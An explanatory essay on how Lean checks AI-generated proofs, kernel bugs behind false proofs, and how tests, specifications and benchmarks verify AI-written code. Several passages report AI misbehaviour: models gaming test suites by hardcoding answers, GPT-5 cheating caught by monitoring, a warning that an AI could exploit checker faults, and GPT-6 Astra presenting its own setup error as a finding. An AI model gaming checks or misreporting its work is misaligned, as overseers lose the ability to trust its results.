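On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and only a four-page announcement came with it (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading the code at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. By the next day, programs on several people's computers had confirmed that every step is valid.

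A formal proof can certify a general theorem like this one, which no single example could prove. AI systems began writing formal proofs long enough for theorems of this size only in 2026.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every statement is a *type*, which is roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking the proof means checking that the object fits the description. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that turns every such pair (a, b) into the pair (b, a). To check it, Lean only has to confirm that b is a proof of B and a is a proof of A.

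Calculation can also be part of a proof. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and it defines addition by two rules: adding 0 to n gives n, and adding the number after m to n gives the number after n + m. These rules turn 2 + 2 into the number after the number after 2, which is 4. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can be tiny because Lean does the calculation while checking it. A short proof can therefore be slow to check if it leaves a large calculation to Lean.

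Lean's *kernel* checks proofs. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. People rarely write the proof objects that the kernel checks. They write commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", which other parts of Lean turn into a proof object. An AI system can also write these commands, or write a program that builds the object directly. Nobody needs to trust any of these steps, because the kernel checks the finished object.

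Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on. An author who leaves a gap marks it with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom, so the gap appears on the list.

Lean's logic seems to be about as safe as the rest of mathematics. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) compared it with the standard axioms of set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes exist, which is a stronger assumption than most mathematics needs. They showed that both systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, a form the Riemann hypothesis can take. A false theorem in Lean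 would therefore require either a contradiction in this version of set theory, which nobody has found, or a mistake in the software.

### From twenty work-years to eleven days

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales, who proved the conjecture, recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. People had to translate each step by hand.

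In March 2026, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions. The formalization was about 500,000 lines long and was later pruned to 200,000. In August, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a multi-year community project to formalize it in 2024. According to Anthropic, Claude took 11 days and worked largely without human help. Anthropic's technical report puts the formalization at 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated filler.

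That is more than a million lines a day. Mathlib, which over 700 contributors have built since 2017, has 2.5 million lines. Line count is a poor measure of mathematics, though, because AI-written Lean is often far longer than it needs to be.

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is also easier in one respect than proving something new. The generator had a correct proof to follow, so a formal proof was already known to exist.

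### The October release

OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in early October 2026. Buzzard examined them in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, and writes that around 45% came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with code, which would be closer to 40%.

The best-known result in the release concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

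ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and a standard method extends it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and all further negative even numbers, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. This is the Riemann hypothesis, and the line of numbers with real part 1/2 is the *critical line*.

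The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, which gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to n. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is little more than the square root of n.

OpenAI's *quasi-Riemann* result is a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it places all the nontrivial zeros within 3/8 of the critical line, so their real parts lie between 1/8 and 7/8. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to roughly n to the power 7/8. If n has 1,000 digits, the error has at most about 875 digits, whereas the full hypothesis gives about 500. Before October, nobody had proved such a bound with any exponent below 1. Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes that the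 result already has most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Quanta Magazine describes the generalized version, which also covers the related L-functions.

By 12 November, three papers in the release had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Eight days later, Aaronson wrote that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

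These counts are weaker evidence for Lean than they seem. If retractions were random, all three would be of papers without Lean code about one time in five or six. The three retracted papers also share an error, so they may amount to one event. Papers are retracted only when somebody finds a mistake, and that is less likely for papers with Lean code if readers trust them and spend less time on them. A better argument for Lean is that it normally rejects a formal proof with a wrong sign.

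### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard's post explains what someone needs to know before concluding that a theorem is correct because it "was checked in Lean". He asks four questions, particularly about code that an AI has written. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website written by AI agents, quotes all four. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
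2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically put these questions to OpenAI's papers, although he had no reason to think that any would fail.

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well-formed.

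A mistake like this one does little damage, because nobody can prove the resulting statement. Misstatements that are true but too weak are more dangerous. For example, if the Lean version covered only exponents divisible by 4, the kernel would accept a proof of it, but Fermat had already proved that case in the seventeenth century.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the concepts it needs. The company Axiom has announced an AI-generated formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that each of them belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic* groups. Most of the sporadic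 groups are still missing from Mathlib. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that the statement depends on.

Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a reasonable argument that no wrong definition leaves a real simple group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could exist. The argument is weaker against a definition that covers too much. If one entry on the list included every finite simple group, the claim that each group appears somewhere on the list would be trivial to prove.

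Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's theorem. Buzzard found that this was true of around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or about 13%. OpenAI had supplied code to go with each paper without claiming that it stated the paper's theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive, rather than the conjecture.

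Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of AI-generated code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because it could in principle delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

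Code can display one theorem and prove another, for instance if an imported file gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. It can also add its own axioms. Comparator, a tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, checks for both problems. Someone other than the prover writes a short "challenge" file containing the statement with a gap in place of the proof. Comparator then confirms that the submitted code proves the same statement and uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

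Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why it matters which axioms a proof uses. The security company wrote a few lines that appeared to prove the theorem, and Lean's editor marked them as correct. The lines exploited a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the piece starts at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be derived from a contradiction. To use the compiled code's result, the proof had to assume a fourth axiom, which trusts the compiler. Anyone who asked for the list of axioms the proof uses would have seen it there. The Lean team fixed the underlying fault within five days.

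### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's fourth question is about the kernel itself. In the summer of 2026, a mistake in the kernel let through a false theorem that checking the list of axioms would not have exposed.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

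In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, explains what went wrong. Users can define new types, and a definition may refer to another type that takes a parameter, as "list of numbers" has "numbers" as its parameter. For such nested definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If none of the components of the parameterized type mentioned its parameter, the auxiliary type omitted the parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there was enough to derive a contradiction. The rest of Lean would normally have caught the expression first, so exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

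Nanoda did check that position, but a different bug let it accept a wrong type name elsewhere. Its developers had fixed this bug about a week before the Lean bug came to light, but the false proof was checked with an older version. The proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

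On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team produced a fix an hour later. According to the release notes for Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could get past Comparator too. Six days earlier, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol and which did not affect Comparator.

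In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to criticize Lean's design. Lean stores complete proof objects so that other programs can recheck them. Isabelle doesn't need to, because its programming language guarantees that only the kernel can create a theorem. Paulson argues that storing the proofs is a burden that forces more features into the kernel, and compares it to towing a spare car that also turns out not to work. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the original kernel had accepted. He also points out that Isabelle has had such bugs.

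Two days later, however, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for more mistakes. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

A false proof is very unlikely to pass two kernels with unrelated bugs by chance. But an AI search can find loopholes in a kernel, as AlphaEvolve did in its scorers, and the Collatz proof relied on weaknesses in both kernels at once. Checking with two kernels gives much better protection if both are up to date.

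In addition to fixes for individual bugs, Lean now comes with four more kernels and a single command that checks a project with all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 15 October 2026). One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is itself free of contradictions. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

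The guarantee still leaves some risk. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is somewhat circular, although an accidental bug would matter only if it affected exactly that proof. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also let a false theorem through. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Two unrelated compilers are unlikely to have the same fault.

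### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis without success, but according to Anthropic the attempt produced a new partial result, which also has a Lean proof. By November, Alpöge had proofs of the full hypothesis and the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders on division by a fixed number. "Generalized Riemann hypothesis" often refers to a larger family of functions, but Sutherland (2026) points out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that here it covers only the Dirichlet L-functions.

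Bartosz Naskręcki's guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one very hard step and two that are well understood:

1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to x and subtract their expected size. Show that suitable combinations of these sums never rise above x to a power only slightly greater than 1/2, throughout arbitrarily late stretches that each run from some number Y to Y^1.5. This is the hard step, and it uses a large amount of modern number theory.
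2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would leave a trace in the sums that these bounds rule out. So there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the critical line. Any zero to the left of it would have a mirror image to the right, so all the nontrivial zeros are on the line.

Anyone who wants to trust the result without following this argument can ask Buzzard's four questions instead. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, went through them the day after the release and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

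The first question was unusually easy because the statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written it before the proof existed, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains each clause of this short sentence. Without the exception for trivial zeros, s = −2 would refute it. The exception for 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll's construction happens to give ζ(1) the value (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Their first version of the statement did not exclude 1, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been trivially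 false. Because the value is not 0, the exception makes no difference.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with Alpöge's release, so they needed a more careful reading. One is that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 lies on the critical line. It would be false if the range included 0, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0.

The other three questions were mainly a matter of computing power:

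- **Compiling.** All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and dozens of people reported the same result.
- **Proving the statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms.
- **Kernel bugs.** Sutherland exported the complete proof as one file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after just over three minutes on 64. The file contains only the proof, so no malicious program in the source code could interfere.

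The version of con-leche included with Lean could not process one type in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer one. Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files, all five of which leave a calculation to the kernel. It accepted them once he raised the limit.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran his own check with the same result. He also lists the checks of a shorter version, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released on 25 November. It is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length, and six kernels accepted it within a day.

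Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of three AI systems, but this project has gone more slowly. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The machine check was complete before anyone had written an account of the proof that a number theorist could read from beginning to end.

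On the day of the release, before most of the checks had finished, Aaronson bet that the proof would hold up. He also warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use Lean's remaining faults to prove something false. The Collatz episode makes this warning hard to dismiss, but a false proof would now have to pass several current kernels, including one whose reliability has been formally proved.

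### What still needs an expert

Programs can now answer Buzzard's second, third and fourth questions, apart from writing the challenge file. Running them takes money and memory, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs and should get the same answer.

Answering the first question still requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Artificial Wasteland's agents asked the four questions about the 26 Lean files behind their own website. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files prove, and two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean. AI agents did both the writing and the reading, so they may have missed errors. Still, the result fits Buzzard's figure of 38 out of 290. In both cases, the usual problem was that the formal theorem differed from the claim people were likely to attach to it.

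How much an expert has to read depends more on the definitions behind the statement than on the length of the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis and the related theorems, an expert has to read about twenty lines, because experts had already added the zeta function and L-functions to Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups requires reading around 5,600 lines, and the Hodge conjecture more than 10,000. Adding the missing definitions to Mathlib would reduce this reading, and experts would have to check each definition only once.

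AI-generated libraries could make certified theorems harder to check. De Moura reports that Tau Ceti already has over 3 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The additional kernels that recheck proofs can't yet handle projects of that size, though faster methods may solve this. Finding people to read the definitions will be harder. A definition can also change its meaning while its text stays the same. The two versions of the Riemann proof use different releases of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that some of the lower-level definitions behind their identical statements differ. Nobody had yet formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

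## Programming: what tests and specifications can check

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so people can use it to prove that a program works. Like many conjectures, the claim that a program works usually covers infinitely many cases, or too many to check one by one. A function of one 8-bit number has only 256 possible inputs, so a test can try them all, but a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸.

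Programs have an advantage over proofs in ordinary language because a computer can run them. The online essay *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) therefore counts coding among the tasks that are easier to check than to do. It adds that unit tests, which are small tests of single parts of a program, can verify larger systems only "to an extent".

### A sorting function that loses numbers

Suppose a language model has to write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the function it writes removes duplicates before sorting. Given 2, 1, 2, the function returns 1, 2 instead of 1, 2, 2.

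The compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, will not catch the error. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and in a language such as Rust those rules also prevent many memory errors. But this function takes a list of whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers, as it should, so the compiler accepts it. It would also accept a function that always returns an empty list.

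A test suite might not notice either. Suppose it contains four tests:

- 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3.
- 9, −4, 0 should give −4, 0, 9.
- A list containing only 5 should stay the same.
- An empty list should stay empty.

The function passes them all, because no list has a repeated number. Adding random tests may not help. If each list has ten numbers between 1 and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so a thousand such tests would miss the mistake about 96% of the time. With numbers from 0 to 9, nearly every list would expose it. The false-positive rate of a test suite therefore depends on whether its author thought of the right kind of input.

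The third checker is a formal specification with a proof. For sorting, the specification requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. The faulty function fails the second condition whenever a number repeats. Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

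A computer can test both conditions on any input without an answer key, but only a proof covers all inputs. For a simple sorting method the proof is short:

1. To insert a number into an ordered list, put it just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The list stays in order and gains exactly one number.
2. To sort a list, set its first number aside, sort the rest and insert the first number into the result.
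3. An empty list is already sorted. If the method works for every list of n numbers, step 1 shows that it works for every list of n + 1 numbers, so it works for all lists.

A version that drops repeats has no such proof, because inserting 2 into the list 1, 2 would have to produce three numbers, and this version produces only two.

Testing can miss a mistake for years. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that Java's standard sorting method, which programmers had used for years, never crashes. The proof failed because the method crashes on certain lists of about 67 million items.

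A proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as running time. A sorting program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one satisfies both conditions, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years.

### Test suites against maintainers' judgement

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code from before a fix, along with a description of the problem, and writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. According to Epoch AI, the result then depends on two sets of tests, one that failed before the fix and should now pass, and one that already passed and should still pass.

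In a real project, maintainers decide which patches to accept. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the tasks and came from five models, the newest from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated 68% as the highest achievable acceptance rate and scaled the scores to it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

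Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers were 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The figures also give a rough estimate of the test suites' false-positive rate. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers' adjusted rate was about 32%. So about 68% of the attempts were not good enough, and the tests accepted roughly a third of those. If a model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, about one in 350 of its accepted patches would be good.

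The estimate counts every rejected patch as wrong, which is harsh. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected many for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. It also says better prompting could probably fix many of these faults. The gap seemed to be widening by about 10 points a year, but that trend mostly disappears among models that were leading when they came out.

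Test suites can also reject good patches. Maintainers looked at failed patches on 27 tasks and found such an error on only one. But OpenAI notes that tests written alongside a human fix can be too strict, accepting that fix but rejecting other valid solutions. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

In an earlier METR study, from 2025, human fixes averaged over 500 lines, compared with 17 in the later study. It compared test results with METR's own code review for one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 tasks. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its patches was ready to merge. The sample is small, and METR's reviewers were not maintainers, so the later study is better evidence.

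These results may help explain a surprising trial from the same year, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. By then, leading models could pass the tests on about half of SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that the slowdown is slightly less surprising if many patches that pass the tests still need work.

A model can also pass tests without attempting the task. For example, its sorting function could store the four expected answers from the suite above and return each one for the matching input. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that automated monitoring of GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating. Hiding the tests makes this harder, but a model that can run them while it works has a strong incentive to find their gaps.

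### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's best-known measurement is a model's *time horizon*, the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

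The same report includes tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is unclear how a design can be above the bar and still not be useful, but the models are clearly improving.

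The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

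The horizons are also much shorter on companies' own work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on tasks that its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that for tasks models complete 80% of the time, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His benchmark figures are extrapolations from another index, so the ratios are rough, but only a very large error could eliminate gaps of this size.

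Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People graded the results by hand against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that need judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

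That mistake would have passed many automatic checks. The code ran and the data were real, but the conclusion was wrong because of how GPT-6 Astra had set up the experiment.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the newer models in the November round also fell short. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The index, which is made mostly from automatically graded tests, therefore did not show a 17-point difference. One organisation's work is a narrow sample, and its staff may favour their own way of doing things. Epoch AI also drops tasks when models become good enough at them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and the staff now partly automate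 that step.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a much wider range of work. It has 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video production. People judge how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

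Models are also improving fast at work that has no automatic check. There is a gap between the two kinds of task at any given moment, but it is not evidence that progress depends on checkers. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. Companies have also put most of their effort into those two fields, so it is hard to separate the effect of the checker from the effect of that effort.

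### Programs that come with proofs

A test suite with a false-positive rate of a third looks poor beside a proof assistant, which is a good reason to ask models for proofs of their programs as well. Three languages are common for this:

- In Dafny, the author writes conditions next to the code, such as "the output is in order". An automatic solver tries to prove them. When it gets stuck, the author adds hints, often statements that stay true each time a loop repeats.
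- Verus works in a similar way for programs in Rust, which many companies already use.
- In Lean, the author has to supply more of the proof.

*A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Bursuc and colleagues in September 2025, contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problems differ between the languages, but this order is what one would expect if the solver completes more of the proof in Dafny. Adding an explanation of the task in ordinary language did not help the models significantly. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the model is given the program and only adds hints, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

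The rates for Lean are probably out of date. They date from before AI systems wrote formal proofs millions of lines long, and a proof about a short program is usually far easier than a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The largest verified systems used to take many years of expert work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code, and took about 20 person-years. AI can now do much of this kind of work. Claude, for example, wrote Con-leche, a verified Lean kernel.

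Proofs prevent bugs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found cases of the central part producing wrong code in every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose central part has a formal proof.

### The difficulty moves into the specification

Suppose the sorting specification requires the output to be in order and to "contain the same numbers as the input". The lists 2, 1, 2 and 1, 2 contain the same numbers, so the faulty function meets this specification, and a solver can prove that it does. The proof then gives false confidence, as a correct Lean proof of the wrong theorem does.

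The specification for sorting takes one line, so a careful reader has a good chance of noticing a mistake in it. Most software needs a much longer specification. One for a compiler must define the meaning of two programming languages, and one for a payroll system must include the tax law. Someone has to read these definitions, just as someone has to read the definitions behind a theorem about finite simple groups.

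Models make mistakes with specifications too. Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, grades the program, the specification and the proof separately. A good specification accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one. The best model wrote one for only about half of the tasks, and it found proofs for fewer than 5%. CLEVER, another Lean benchmark from that year, requires a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a human-written one that it has not seen. No model completed the whole process on more than one of the 161 problems.

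CLEVER's method is strict, but it needs a correct specification to compare with, which nobody has in ordinary work. An easier method is to test the specification on outputs known to be wrong. For example, a specification for sorting is too weak if it accepts 1, 2 as the sorted form of 2, 1, 2. Like any test suite, this only catches mistakes that whoever writes the tests thinks to check for, and someone who didn't think of repeated numbers could miss this one.

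Experts also get specifications wrong, and the tools and code around a verified program can have bugs too. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the programs to the network and the disk. The researchers found none in the verified protocols.

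A formal specification is still usually worth having. It is often much shorter than the program, it does not change when someone rewrites the program to run faster, and a flaw in it is easier to find than a flaw in thousands of lines of code.

### Which programming work has a cheap check

The cheapest checks exist where somebody has already settled what the program should do. The table gives a rough classification.

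| Work | Quick check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | Time it and compare its outputs with the old version's | Inputs that nobody tried, and code that is hard to read |
| Rewriting a program in another language | Run both versions on the same inputs | Mistakes in the original |
| Writing a component with a short specification | A proof, or tests of the specification on many inputs | Anything the specification leaves out |
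| Fixing a reported bug | Repeat the steps that caused it | Damage elsewhere, and poor style |
| Finding a security hole | Exploit it | Other holes |
| Keeping a large program easy to change | None | Not applicable |
| Designing a screen that people find easy to use | None, except trials with users | Not applicable |

Optimization is the programming task most like the 17-point colouring. A program's running time is a number, so a search can improve it step by step, and the old version provides the right answers for checking the new one. AlphaEvolve, for example, achieved a 23% speedup in an important piece of the software that trains Google's Gemini models. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. A major part of the evidence was an optimization contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought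 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Rewriting a program is unusual because the original serves as a specification. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but they can run it and compare the results. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI guessed that the same work would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks.

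*LLM's Verification Problem* gives translating a paragraph from one human language to another as an example of a task that is about as hard to check as to do, because the checker has to translate it again. A translated program is easier to check, because a computer can run both versions on a million inputs and compare the outputs, which isn't possible with a paragraph. Someone can also prove that the two versions always agree, and for a short program this may be easier than writing a specification from scratch.

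Maintainability has a clear enough meaning, which is how much work future changes will take, but the only direct way to check it is to wait and see, as with Wei's example of a new diet. Maintainers' reviews are a noisy prediction of that work, since maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that other reviewers had accepted. Usability is quicker to check because a company can watch people use a screen for an afternoon, but it can't do this for thousands of candidate designs.

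Unclear requirements are harder still. A customer who asks for "a simple booking system" may not know whether two people should be able to share a booking until someone asks. Until then, a checker has no right answer to compare with. Epoch AI's designers faced a mild version of this problem when they gave Fable 5.1 many examples of their style. It produced a chart crammed with information, which broke a rule no one had written down, while a designer with the same task drew a clean one.

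Most software projects contain work from several rows of the table. A team can sometimes move part of the work to a higher row by splitting it. For example, the team can agree on what a booking is and then have a model write the function that finds free dates, though reaching that agreement takes as long as before.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

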